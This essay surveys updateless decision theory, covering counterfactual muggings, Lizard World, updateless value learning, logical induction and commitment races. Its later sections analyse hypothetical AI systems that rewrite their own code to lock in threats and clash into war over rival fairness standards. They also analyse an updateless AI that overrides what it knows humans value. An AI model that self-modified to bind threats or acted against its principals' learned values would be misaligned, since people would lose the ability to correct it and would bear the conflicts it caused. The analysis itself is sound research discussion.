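In Version A, Omega considers what the agent would have done on heads after seeing the same demonstration. If *h* is the probability of heads given that demonstration, paying is worthwhile when $100 × (1 − *h*) is more than $10 × *h*, or when *h* is below 10/11. With this prior, an agent that has seen *n* tosses, all heads, should assign probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) to heads on the next toss. After nine heads in a row, *h* is exactly 10/11, and after a tenth the agent refuses to pay.

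In Version B, Omega considers every demonstration the agent might have seen. If the coin lands tails, Omega pays the $100 with a probability equal to the total probability of the demonstrations after which the agent would pay.

Suppose the agent sees ten heads in a row, which had a prior probability of 1/11. The next table shows how much paying after this demonstration adds to the value of the agent's policy, as judged in advance.

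| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain on tails | 1/11 × 1/12 × $100 = $0.76 | 1/11 × 1/2 × $100 = $4.55 |
| Expected cost on heads | 1/11 × 11/12 × $10 = $0.83 | 1/11 × 11/12 × $10 = $0.83 |
| Pays after ten heads? | No | Yes |

The expected gain is larger in Version B because a promise to pay after ten heads also brings in money when the agent sees some other demonstration and the coin lands tails. In Version B the agent would pay after any demonstration, since the expected gain is always greater than the expected cost. The agent has seen the same ten heads in both versions and could state the same odds on the next toss, but it uses that evidence in its decision only when Omega uses it too.

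This is sensible if the agent is right about which version it is in. But it can rely only on its prior to judge how Omega is likely to behave, and how Omega's behaviour in one case depends on the agent's in another. If the prior contains too many such dependencies, the agent will ignore evidence it should use.

### The weekly mugging

Demski's *in defense of open minded udt* gives two cases in which the agent seems to ignore what it knows for too long. In the first, Omega tosses a fair coin, tells the agent that it has lost, and asks for $100. If the agent had won, Omega would have paid it $10,000 for being willing to hand over the $100 after a loss. The agent pays. A week later, Omega returns with the same request, based on the same toss, and says it will keep coming every week forever. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have come every week with $10,000.

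Under the prior, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 a week. The result is the same in week 100 as in week 1, so the UDT agent never stops paying. After a hundred weeks it has given Omega $10,000 for the sake of an outcome it knew from the start had not happened.

Many people would pay the first time and feel foolish by the hundredth. But a defender of UDT can point out that this is equivalent to a single mugging with the payment spread out. Over fifty years, the agent risks about $260,000 for an even chance of about $26 million, which looks like a good bet to accept in advance. Demski later conceded in discussion that the example mainly persuades people who already share the intuition behind it.

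The case is more troubling if the prior was a mistake. The promise to pay is worth making only if the agent's chance of winning is above 1 in 101. Suppose more careful thought would have put that chance at 1 in 1,000. The promise was then worth 0.001 × $10,000 − 0.999 × $100 = −$89.90 a week. An agent whose prior puts the chance at 50% will still keep paying, because UDT has no step for replacing the 50%. Demski also describes a version that uses a digit of pi instead of the coin, where the agent pays for the sake of an outcome that was never possible.

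### Lizard World

In Demski's second case, which doesn't need a long series of payments, the agent's prior gives some probability to being in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards there admire agents that update, and give a large reward to any agent whose policy is to act as an updating agent would. That policy includes refusing to pay Omega if the agent finds itself on Earth.

Let *e* be the prior probability of Lizard World and *R* the reward, and suppose that on Earth the agent will face the original $10 mugging. A policy of paying is worth $45 if the agent is on Earth and nothing in Lizard World. A policy of refusing is worth nothing on Earth and *R* in Lizard World. The agent therefore refuses to pay on Earth when

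*eR* > 45 × (1 − *e*).

| Prior probability of Lizard World | Reward above which the agent refuses on Earth |
|---|---|
| 50% | $45 |
| 1% | $4,455 |
| One in a million | About $45 million |

Even if the agent has lived on Earth for years and is certain that there are no lizards, the formula still uses the prior probability of Lizard World, not the current one. The agent gives up the benefits of being a payer on Earth and receives nothing from the lizards.

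More than $45 could be at stake. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, being a payer is worth $999,000, so a UDT agent whose prior gives Lizard World a one-in-a-million chance would be left in the desert if the reward there were a little under $1 trillion.

The lizards' offer is itself a counterfactual mugging, so UDT is following its own rule correctly. But the case undermines the usual claim that UDT agents pay Omega. That claim assumes the agent's prior matches the problem description and contains nothing else relevant to the choice. A realistic agent would have existed for some time and gathered evidence that it was facing Omega. It would pay only if nothing else in its prior outweighed the $45, which Demski considers a large assumption.

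An agent that has to learn what kind of world it lives in needs a broad prior, because it can't come to believe something to which its prior gives no probability. A designer who tried to prevent the trouble by giving the agent a narrow prior that leaves out the lizards would therefore limit what the agent could learn. The standard theoretical example of a broad prior is the Solomonoff prior, which gives some probability to every world that a computer program could generate, including Lizard World and countless worlds like it.

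Some of these worlds may cancel out. If one set of lizards rewards agents for refusing and an equally likely set rewards them just as much for paying, the two sets together don't affect the choice. Demski accepts this and agrees that the original argument overstated how often imaginary worlds would control the agent. But the worlds may not balance exactly, and if the rewards are large enough, a small imbalance could outweigh everything the agent knows about Earth.

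Strange hypotheses can also mislead agents that do update. An updating agent might never eat apples because its prior makes it likely that a hidden god rewards abstainers after death. But that hypothesis can influence the agent only while it is compatible with everything the agent has seen. Lizard World can influence a UDT agent even after the evidence has ruled it out, which is a more serious weakness because further observation can't correct it.

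### Learning what to value

In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski asks whether the same problem would prevent an updateless AI from learning what people want. In the example, the AI's designers know that humans value either puppies or rainbows, and give each possibility a probability of 50%. Within three seconds of starting, the AI will be able to tell which one humans value, and it can then fill the universe with either. A universe full of rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, while one full of puppies is worth 90 if humans value puppies, because puppies are harder to make.

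The AI chooses its policy in advance. In one version of the problem, each possible set of human values concerns only the world where humans have those values. In the other, the values extend to all worlds, so humans who value puppies also want puppies in the hypothetical world where humans value rainbows. Demski calls such values "nosy neighbors".

| Policy | Expected utility, own world only | Expected utility, both worlds |
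|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whichever humans value | 95 | 95 |
| Make whichever humans do not value | 0 | 95 |

In the first version, the best policy is to find out what humans value and make that, so the AI learns without updating. In the second, the best policy is to make rainbows whatever the AI observes. If humans value puppies, the AI will still fill their universe with rainbows, even though it will know what they value within three seconds.

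Values of the second kind are not absurd. A person who cares about what happens in an abstract mathematical system, whether or not anyone runs it on a computer, already cares about things outside the actual world. The AI could also have reason to make rainbows if it believed someone in one world was simulating the other and rewarding or punishing it for what it did there.

One reader replied that always making rainbows is correct in the second version. If each set of values counts both worlds equally, it doesn't matter which world the AI is in, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski agrees, provided that the 50% figures accurately describe what the designers want. But if they describe the designers' uncertainty about their true values, only one possibility is true, and if it is puppies, always making rainbows is an avoidable disaster. The reader's answer maximizes expected utility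 by the prior, so Demski needs something other than the prior to explain what is wrong with it.

### Is there any better standard than the prior?

*in defense of open minded udt* uses an imaginary critic to present the view of a committed UDT defender, who would deny that an agent can appeal to anything beyond its prior. The critic holds that the prior is the most accurate description of reality the agent can give. On this view, if a UDT agent passes up the act that seems best on Earth, it does so for what its prior counts as a good reason. An agent that eventually ignored such reasons would do worse by its own standard, and would want to modify itself to stop ignoring them.

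Demski answered the last point in 2024 by saying that nobody had proved that UDT agents avoid self-modification, and that an agent with a broad, foolish prior would probably rewrite itself. The theorem for UDT 1.1 makes this answer harder to defend for an agent that can work out its whole policy at the start. If the agent's prior favors ceasing to listen to the lizards, its policy already includes doing so. The answer is still plausible for an agent that can't calculate so far ahead. But the theorem doesn't help to show that the agent should stick to its prior, since it evaluates every policy by that same prior.

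The imaginary critic also cites the philosopher Ben Levinstein, who showed that if an agent rates sets of beliefs by how well it expects to choose when using them, it tends to rate its own highest. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance of rain will expect bets based on that figure to do at least as well as bets based on any other. So an agent should never want to exchange its prior for another.

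Demski replies that this holds only for alternatives the agent can write down in full. Alice may think Bob's beliefs about the weather are better than hers because he has seen the forecast, even though she doesn't know what he believes. She may trust her own future beliefs for the same reason. The critic answers that when Alice finds out what Bob thinks, she can treat it as one more observation and use her existing prior to decide how to respond. But to plan for this in advance, she would need to consider every state of belief Bob might be in. She might not have room for them all if Bob's mind is at least as large as hers, as her own later mind may also be.

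This argument might show only that an agent with limited computing power can use updating as a less demanding substitute for UDT. Demski wants a stronger conclusion, and asks the critic to imagine that we know exactly what humans value and can build a UDT agent with any prior we like. The critic would give it our own prior. An agent with a broader prior would sacrifice our interests for the sake of worlds we don't believe in, and an agent whose prior included too much information would turn down bargains we would want it to accept.

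But we don't know exactly what our own prior is. Suppose we have narrowed it down to two candidates, the AI could find out which one is right, and according to one of them, an AI that stayed undecided between them would cause a catastrophe. The critic agrees that this AI should update on which candidate is correct. Demski then points out that we are in the same position, since we are still working out which prior to use. Demski adds that we are unsure which prior we *endorse*, rather than what we happen to believe, and that a reason from a prior we might reject on reflection is not necessarily a good reason.

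This answer seems right about people, who have no explicit prior and often change their minds about how to weigh evidence. It is less clear that the example with two candidates requires the AI to update. As with human values, a UDT agent could adopt the policy of finding out which candidate is correct and then following it. This works unless what happens in one candidate's world depends on what the agent does in the other's, as in Lizard World. A broad enough prior over priors would contain candidates like that, and Demski thinks they are hard to exclude in advance.

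One reviewer of the post says more bluntly that an agent can't be perfectly updateless and also learn. To learn, it must eventually stop acting for the sake of worlds it has ruled out, and it then loses whatever it would have gained by continuing to do so. The reviewer compares this to exploring a place that may contain deadly traps. A cautious explorer has to rely on prior beliefs about where the traps are, and so will never discover some opportunities.

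Demski sketches a principle called Eventual Learning, under which an agent ignores each observation for a while but eventually acts on it. Other proposals would let the agent revise its prior. But an agent that already follows UDT with a single fixed prior has no reason to adopt any of these proposals unless doing so has the highest expected utility under that prior. Its designers would have to build in the ability to doubt the prior before the agent first used that prior to choose a policy.

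## What happens to mathematics the agent had not yet worked out?

The updateless agents described so far could immediately work out everything that followed from their priors, so they lacked only observations at the start. A real program also starts with unfinished reasoning. It may have all the information it needs to answer a question but not know the answer because it hasn't done the calculation. If it commits to the policy that looks best at the start, it also commits to its early guesses about mathematics.

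*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty using the example of a computer whose program we know. We may be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss we didn't see. This uncertainty is *empirical*, and thinking alone can't remove it. We may also know the input and still be unsure of the output, because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even and we haven't worked that out ourselves. This is **logical uncertainty**, uncertainty about facts that follow from what we know but that we haven't yet computed. More thinking can remove it without any new observation.

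Standard probability theory doesn't allow for logical uncertainty. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies, in the logician's sense, that it is. An agent that obeys the rule must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. A textbook prior assigns probability 1 to every mathematical truth, and no program has such a prior.

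### A mugging on a digit of pi

Omega can run the counterfactual mugging with the millionth digit of pi instead of a coin. With Nesov's original stakes, Omega asks for $100 if the digit is odd. If it is even, Omega pays $10,000, provided the agent would have handed over the $100 on an odd digit. An agent that hasn't computed the digit thinks odd and even are equally likely, so it expects a policy of paying to earn $4,950 on average, the same as in each week of the weekly mugging. But by the time Omega asks for the money, the agent has computed the digit and knows it is odd.

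In the coin version, the agent pays because of an outcome that could have happened, but here the winning outcome was never possible. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) suggests that the agent should probably pay anyway if it had to choose a decision algorithm before it could compute the digit. The algorithm would then pay even if someone showed it a proof that it had lost.

An argument for paying came up in the discussion of Wei Dai's post *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012). Suppose the agent can't yet compute the digit and must write the program that will face Omega. The program will be able to compute the digit, but this doesn't help, because Omega asks for money only if the digit is odd. The agent therefore only has to decide whether the program pays when asked. Deciding that it pays is equivalent to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the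 digit is even and loses $100 if it is odd. An agent that is willing to bet on digits of pi at all should accept. On this view, the agent should "freeze" its initial logical uncertainty and keep acting on it.

A critic in the same discussion replied that a proof differs from an observation. Seeing how a coin landed tells an agent which of two possible situations it is in, and it can still care about the other one. Proving that the digit is odd shows that only one situation was ever possible, so the agent should give the other no weight. One reply was that about half of all such digits are even, so an agent that meets a hundred Omegas using different digits earns about $495,000 if it always pays and nothing if it always refuses. The critic objected that this is a different problem, since the original involved a single digit that the agent already knows. That seems right, but an agent choosing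 an algorithm for general use does face the problem with many digits, and there it should choose to pay.

### The paperclip and staple maximizers

Dai's own puzzle is about a bargain between an agent that cares only about paperclips and another that cares only about staples. Omega has computed the millionth digit of pi and used it to decide which of them controls the universe and what the universe can produce.

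| Millionth digit | Agent in control | What the universe can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Even | Staple maximizer | 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples |
| Odd | Paperclip maximizer | 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples |

The paperclip maximizer has checked that the digit is odd. The staple maximizer now asks it to hand over the universe, arguing that before either knew the digit, both would have agreed that whichever agent got control would give it to the other. That deal was worth ½ × 10²⁰ paperclips to the paperclip maximizer, compared with ½ × 10¹⁰ without it.

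If the paperclip maximizer honours the deal, it gets no paperclips, and the universe in which the staple maximizer would have returned the favour is mathematically impossible. But an agent that always refuses once it knows the digit can't make the deal beforehand, when the deal is worth ten billion times as much as the alternative. Dai points out that an agent that updates on mathematics would want to rewrite itself before it could compute the digit, so that its successor would honour the deal. The rewrite would fix the agent's mathematical knowledge as of when it modifies itself, much as Son-of-CDT fixes its causal counterfactuals at 7:00. An agent that is already updateless about mathematics would hand over the universe without a rewrite.

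The critic, who had argued for keeping the universe, changed sides more than once and ended up unsure. Dai admitted to being equally confused.

In his post, Dai also asks how far to take this reasoning, and what deal the agent would have made if it didn't know that the first digit of pi is odd, or that 1 + 1 = 2. We can easily imagine not having computed the millionth digit, but it is much harder to say what an agent would want if it knew no arithmetic, since it would have no way to compare two deals.

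In Dai's more practical example, two people are building an AI together and disagree about its goals. They could agree now on how much weight to give each person's goals, but the weights will probably look wrong once they know how powerful the AI is and how efficiently it can achieve each goal. Or they could have the AI set the weights later, using a formal bargaining rule. The AI would know more by then, but what it knew might put one person in a much stronger bargaining position. A third option is to bargain as though they knew even less than they do now. Dai doesn't say which option is right.

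### How logical induction works

An agent needs probabilities for unproved statements before it can apply UDT to any of these cases. Demski and colleagues start from *logical induction*, which Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues explain in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) by comparing beliefs to prices in a stock market:

1. A theorem prover runs in the background and adds to its list of proved statements each day.
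2. Each day, the reasoner sets prices for shares in mathematical statements. A share pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 50%.
3. Traders, which are computer programs, buy and sell shares at these prices.
4. A trader *exploits* the reasoner if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses do not.
5. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader that runs efficiently can exploit it.

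Suppose the price of "the millionth digit of pi is odd" swung between 30 and 60 cents forever. A trader could make 30 cents a share, again and again, by buying at 30 and selling at 60. A logical inductor's prices can't be exploited this way, so they must eventually settle. It must also learn patterns it can't yet prove. If it kept charging 20 cents for shares in "this digit is a 7", a trader could profit by selling them, because only about one digit in ten is a 7. It therefore learns to price such shares at about 10 cents, even for digits too distant to compute. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can be a logical inductor. Roughly, their program combines more and more traders into a single large one, and each day sets prices at which the large trader would gain nothing by trading.

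These guarantees apply only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after its prices on any finite number of days are replaced with arbitrary numbers. In their example, every price on the 23rd day is zero, so the reasoner gives no credence even to 1 + 1 = 2. It will recover later, but a UDT agent that chose its policy on the 23rd day would go on acting on that day's beliefs.

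The mugging shows how much the agent could lose this way. If its early probability that the digit is even is *p*, it will commit to paying Omega any sum up to $10,000 × *p*/(1 − *p*).

| Early probability that the digit is even | Most the agent would commit to paying |
|---|---|
| 0% | $0 |
| 50% | $10,000 |
| 95% | $190,000 |

The definition of a logical inductor permits all three of these probabilities on an early day. UDT also needs conditional probabilities to work out what would happen *if* the agent followed a given policy, and these can be even worse. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a reasoner that on day 17 gives "A and B" a probability of 12% and B a probability of 1%. The usual formula divides the first by the second, which gives A a probability of 1,200% if B is true.

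Demski and colleagues conclude that an agent's early mathematical beliefs make a "terrible" prior. A designer could start the program with sensible probabilities for the most important statements, but would have to know in advance which ones they were. Logical induction doesn't guarantee that the other early probabilities will be any better than random numbers.

### How long should the agent think before it commits?

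One remedy is to let the agent think before it chooses a policy, but then it can't be updateless about anything it has already worked out. If it computes the millionth digit first, it sees that a policy of paying will cost $100 and bring in nothing, so it chooses to refuse. The harm comes from choosing the policy after the calculation, since an agent that had already committed to paying could compute the digit without losing anything.

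There may be a good time to commit for any one problem. In the mugging, the agent should think long enough to learn that about half the digits of pi are even, but stop before it reaches the millionth. The best time varies between problems. An agent that wants to be updateless about the tenth digit must commit almost immediately, when its opinions about anything harder are still close to arbitrary. If it first thinks long enough to form a sensible opinion about a difficult question, it may learn a great many digits. An agent that chooses its whole policy at one time must accept at least one of these drawbacks.

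*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes running a logical inductor for a short time and using its beliefs to choose a policy for using a much longer run. The policy could be to follow the later beliefs when making ordinary bets, but pay Omega even if the digit turns out to be odd. The post shows that this solves several of the problems that seem to need updateless reasoning about mathematics, but expresses doubt that it offers the insight a real solution would. Someone still has to choose the length of the short run. The agent chooses badly if the run is too short, and may already have computed the digit if it is too long.

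The agent also can't think first and decide afterwards which results to ignore. It would either update on the results by using them to decide, or rely on its early beliefs again.

*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* objects to updatelessness about mathematics because an agent could follow a stupid strategy forever just because it was once wrong about some mathematics. Updateless decision theorists disagree about how early the agent's imagined commitments should be, and some would date them from before the agent existed. The post gives a practical reason for letting the agent work out its commitments later, which is that no agent can think through all of them at the moment it is created. But if the agent judges them by its earliest beliefs, it will use its later, better reasoning to work out what a much more ignorant version of itself would have wanted.

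### Why is a logically updateless theory hard to write down?

In 2023, Martín Soto and Abram Demski tried to specify a version of UDT for agents with logical uncertainty. Logical induction doesn't support a suitable version by itself, so they added further conditions on what counts as rational belief. These conditions let them state one, but Demski and colleagues later judged it "not a very good one". This version also didn't lead to a tiling theorem, so there was no proof that an agent using it would want to keep it.

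Demski and colleagues described two further obstacles in 2025. One is that computation has no clear equivalent of an observation. In the ordinary mugging, the observations are clearly heads and tails. But when an agent thinks, it may change its probabilities for thousands of statements without proving any of them, so a list of the theorems it has proved would leave out most of what it has learned.

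An earlier design, described in *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors*, split the agent into one process that produced logical facts and another that chose a policy. It failed because the design conflated uncertainty about which logical theory is true with uncertainty about what a particular computation will output, and made the agent updateless only about the first.

Demski and colleagues instead treat the agent's entire set of beliefs as its observation. A policy then assigns an action to every complete list of probabilities the agent might come to hold.

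The other obstacle is the size of those lists. To compare policies, the agent needs to know how likely it is to end up with each list. Suppose it has probabilities for 1,000 statements today and will have them for 2,000 tomorrow. A sentence describing tomorrow's list has to include all 2,000 statements and their probabilities, so it is far longer than any statement the agent can assess today. There are also too many possible lists to consider one by one. Even if the agent rounds every probability to a whole percentage, the number of possible lists is 101²⁰⁰⁰, which has more than 4,000 digits.

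Sam Eisenstat has proposed a way around the size problem in unpublished work. A logical inductor has to price only a limited number of statements each day, and can give any probabilities to sentences too long to be among them. Eisenstat uses this freedom to make each change of belief look like an ordinary update on the observation "tomorrow's list is *Q*". For any statement φ that the agent can assess today, the probabilities must satisfy

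P(φ) = sum over *Q* of P(tomorrow's list is *Q*) × *Q*(φ),

where P is today's probability and *Q*(φ) is the probability that list *Q* gives to φ. For example, if the agent thinks tomorrow's list is equally likely to give φ a probability of 80% or 20%, it must give φ a probability of 50% today.

An agent can satisfy this equation uselessly, by being certain that tomorrow's probabilities will be the same as today's, so that every change of mind is something it had thought impossible. The agent must also be able to judge what would happen if it took a particular action in response to one of these enormous lists. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further consistency requirements would make this possible. One is that the expected value of a sum should equal the sum of the expected values. Another, suggested by Soto, is that an agent that believes something about all numbers should believe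 it about each particular number, however long that number takes to write out. They haven't proved that these requirements are enough.

Even if they are, the agent would still use its early beliefs to judge its policies. Demski and colleagues hope that it would act as if it had updated on its calculations whenever doing so helped it, as the agent does with the demonstration tosses in Version A of the biased-coin mugging. But it would have to use those same early beliefs to recognise when updating would help.

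### Updating on calculations but not on observations

A simpler proposal is to be updateless about observations but not about mathematics. The agent still chooses the best policy according to its prior over possible worlds, but it always uses the best mathematics it has worked out so far. It therefore pays in the coin version of the mugging but refuses in the pi version once it has computed the digit.

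The main advantage claimed for this compromise is that the agent never has to prefer an old guess to a calculation it has since done. Bad early guesses about mathematics therefore do no lasting harm, and the agent has no reason to commit before it has thought. It still takes one box in Newcomb's problem and pays the driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker. It does badly in muggings that depend on digits of pi, but defenders expect these to be rare.

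The compromise frees the agent from its old mathematical mistakes, but it doesn't remove every incentive to avoid learning new mathematics. Suppose Omega asks for the $100 before the agent has computed the digit. The agent still values a policy of paying at $4,950, so it will pay if it doesn't compute the digit and refuse if it does. If it can foresee this, it has a reason not to compute it. An agent that was also updateless about mathematics could compute the digit freely, since it would pay either way.

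The agent could deal with this by binding itself before it does the calculation, perhaps by building another agent that will pay. An EDT agent can do the same before it looks into a transparent box. But the agent has to foresee the problem and commit using whatever mathematics it knows at the time. The compromise therefore doesn't tile in these cases, and the agent again has to decide how long to think before it commits.

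Critics of the compromise also object that no sharp boundary separates calculation from observation. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" that we can't cleanly separate truths of logic and meaning from truths about the world, because we test and revise our beliefs together. An agent could learn the millionth digit by working it out, looking it up in a table or using a calculator. The calculator's answer is a mathematical result, but it is also evidence about the state of the calculator's circuits.

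The reply is that the agent needs only a workable definition of the difference between observation and computation. Its designer can give it a prior over possible universes and specify the channel through which it receives data. Anything that arrives through the channel is an observation, and anything the agent calculates internally is a computation. The two also differ in principle, because unlimited computing power would let the agent calculate any digit of pi but would not reveal how an unseen coin had landed. Two agents that classify a few awkward cases differently can discuss them.

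This definition seems good enough, but it makes the agent's behaviour depend on where a calculation happens. If the agent reads in a table that the digit is odd, that counts as an observation, so it remains updateless about the digit and pays Omega, but if it works out the same digit itself, it refuses. Moving the calculation from its own processor to a rented server could therefore change what it does. In the mugging, the agent would rather look the digit up than compute it, because it can expect the $4,950 only if it looks the digit up.

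A clear boundary would also not protect an agent from rivals that remain updateless about mathematics. An agent that updates on all its calculations may work out that a rival has already committed to a demand, and that its best response is to give in.

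## Why would an agent commit before it has thought enough?

An agent that gives in to a rival's earlier commitment would have done better to commit first, before it learned anything about the rival. The rival can reason the same way, so both have a motive to stop thinking and commit early. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) gave the name **commitment race** to situations in which each agent gains by committing before it learns what the others have done.

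### The game of Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each must either swerve or go straight. The next table gives example payoffs, with the first driver's listed first.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| First driver goes straight | 10, −10 | −100, −100 |

A driver does best by doing the opposite of what the other driver does. If *s* is the probability that the other driver swerves, going straight has an expected value of 10*s* − 100(1 − *s*) and swerving has an expected value of −10(1 − *s*). Going straight is therefore better only when *s* is above 90%.

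But suppose the first driver throws the steering wheel out of the window while the second is watching. The second driver must now choose between −10 and −100, so they swerve, and the first driver gets 10. If the second driver had thrown out their wheel first, the payoffs would have been reversed.

Kokotajlo expects races to commit first among agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their acts. These agents don't care whether somebody bullied them into a bad position. They give in to credible threats unless they fear for their reputation, and they make threats whenever they expect the victim to give in without retaliating. When two of them divide a resource, the one that commits first can take most of it.

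Which agent commits "first" depends on how much each knew about the other's commitments when it made its own, not on which commitment came earlier by the clock. If one driver throws out the steering wheel at noon and the other does so a second later without having noticed, neither has won the race, and they crash.

One reader objected that a commitment is useless unless the other side learns of it. In a game of chicken, a blindfolded driver can't see the other driver throw out the steering wheel, so throwing it out achieves nothing. If both drivers are blindfolded, neither has a reason to do it. This is a fair point about drivers, but wearing a blindfold is itself a way of refusing to learn, and the wearer still has to guess whether to swerve. Refusing to learn is also harder for an agent that can discover a rival's commitment just by thinking about how the rival reasons.

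### How the race shortens the time for thought

An agent also has reasons to wait, since it will usually choose better commitments when it knows more. Kokotajlo claims that the race to commit first makes agents commit much sooner than would otherwise be best. Each agent gains by committing early, even though they would all be better off if they all waited. Even without rivals, an agent has to decide how much mathematics to do before it settles on a policy, and rivals give it more to lose from each delay. Becoming updateless is an especially large step because it amounts to making a great many commitments at once.

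Suppose that, after a moment's thought, each driver is 95% sure that the other will swerve. Under that prior, going straight has an expected payoff of 4.5 and swerving −0.5, so both throw out their steering wheels and both get −100. With more thought, either might have realised that the other was probably reasoning the same way, but thinking longer would have risked letting the other commit first.

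Agents can also end up in conflict while trying to be fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies. One defines bullying as demanding more than the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

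For example, suppose two agents, A and B, must divide 100 units of some resource. A can use all 100, but B can use only 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent two thirds of the most it could use, which is about 67 for A and 33 for B. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, A will claim 67 and B will claim 50. Each will see the other's claim as bullying, and they will go to war when they meet years later.

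Parfit described a similar danger in 1984. Two people share an island, and one enslaves the other by becoming someone who always carries out threats and then threatening to blow up the island. The slave escapes by becoming someone who visibly ignores all threats, which makes threatening pointless. But the bomber forgets this for a moment and threatens to blow up the island unless the former slave hands over a coconut. The former slave refuses and both die, even though each had good reason to acquire their disposition.

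Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, but Kokotajlo argues that this may not hold for AI systems. A program can commit itself more firmly than a person by altering its code, and can more easily prove that it has done so. Some AI systems may also be hard to retaliate against. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless after first learning of the idea, and was later glad that the resolution was not binding. Still, Kokotajlo claims only that the problem might be a big one.

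### How much should an act depend on information?

In 2024, Soto argued that commitment races come from a trade-off that no decision theory can avoid. An agent that lets its actions depend on a piece of information can respond well to what it learns, but others may then be able to control its actions by controlling what it will learn.

The game of Chicken shows both sides of this. A *flexible* driver swerves if the other goes straight, and otherwise goes straight. A *stubborn* driver goes straight whatever happens. The table gives each driver's payoff against two kinds of rival.

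| | Rival always goes straight | Rival predicts the driver's policy and does what is best against it |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible driver | −10 | −10 |
| Stubborn driver | −100 | 10 |

The flexible driver never crashes, but the predicting rival exploits this by going straight. The stubborn driver beats the predicting rival but crashes into the other kind. If *q* is the probability of meeting a predicting rival, stubbornness is worth 110*q* − 100, which is more than the flexible driver's −10 only if *q* is above about 82%. A driver that starts with *q* at 90% should be stubborn, and one that starts with *q* at 50% should be flexible.

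The driver wants to know which kind of rival it faces before choosing. But if its choice depends on the answer, a rival that can predict the driver gains by turning itself into one that always goes straight. The driver must therefore decide in advance, using only its prior, whether to let its choice depend on this information. Soto concludes that no rule could tell every agent, regardless of its prior, when to allow such dependence. Two agents may make commitments that clash if their priors differ, or if both are too sure that others will yield.

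Soto doesn't think disaster is inevitable. Agents might notice, before they commit to anything foolish, that some kinds of information are almost always safe to use. The worrying case is an AI system that recognises the race early, while its opinions about other agents are still close to arbitrary.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered that Soto had described updatelessness backwards. Updatelessness prevents information from harming an agent, because the agent responds to whatever it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. An updateless agent therefore has no need to fear information, unless a rival would punish it just for knowing something. Yudkowsky expects such a rival to lose by doing so.

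Yudkowsky also thinks capable agents would not reward a rival for committing first. In an earlier discussion of Kokotajlo's post, he used the Ultimatum Game, in which two players divide $10 and get nothing if they can't agree. Suppose a rival has bound itself to accept no less than $6, and the agent thinks $5 each is fair. The agent should give in with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that the rival gets slightly less than $5 on average. The same method works for larger demands.

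| Rival's demand | Agent gives in with probability just under | Rival expects just under | Agent expects just under |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 5/6 | $5 | $3.33 |
| $8 | 5/8 | $5 | $1.25 |
| $9 | 5/9 | $5 | $0.56 |

This policy costs the agent money when a rival demands $6, since the agent would get $4 by always giving in. But a rival that foresees the policy gains nothing by demanding more than $5, however early it commits.

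Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes and can plan to act on what it learns. The trade-off is about which information it lets affect its actions. The agent has to decide this using its prior, and it can decide badly.

Soto replied that treating $5 as the fair share in the Ultimatum Game already assumes a view about fairness, and that a rival can use the same method to enforce a different one. Suppose the rival sincerely thinks it deserves $6, which leaves $4 as the agent's fair share. When the agent demands $5, the rival gives in only four times in five. When the rival demands $6, the agent gives in about five times in six. Both are following Yudkowsky's method, yet a fifth or a sixth of their deals fail. The loss is modest when a failed deal means getting nothing, but the same failure rate would be terrible if each failure meant war.

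Soto also doubts that greater intelligence would solve the problem. As a Go player improves, it can beat humans more easily, but not a copy of itself. More capable agents may find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to take a larger share.

Yudkowsky has since agreed that this is a basic structural problem he doesn't know how to resolve, and says he was describing properties a solution should have. Wei Dai has thought about the problem on and off since 2009 and doesn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. Kokotajlo expects agents that deserve to be called rational to cope with it, but isn't yet confident that the AI systems people build will be like that.

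Yudkowsky seems right that updatelessness doesn't require ignorance, and that a good policy shouldn't reward bullies. But his method protects both sides only if they have similar ideas of fairness, and Soto asked why their ideas would be similar.

### Would advanced agents agree on how to bargain?

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues against relying on the idea that sufficiently advanced agents will all discover the correct decision theory and so make compatible demands. DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases.

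DiGiovanni separates the problem of being able to commit from the problem of choosing what to commit to, which people often treat as one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Programs that can read each other's code can achieve it by committing to cooperate only with programs that have made the same commitment, and even CDT agents can do this. In Chicken, the players want different outcomes, so being able to commit doesn't settle which outcome to commit to.

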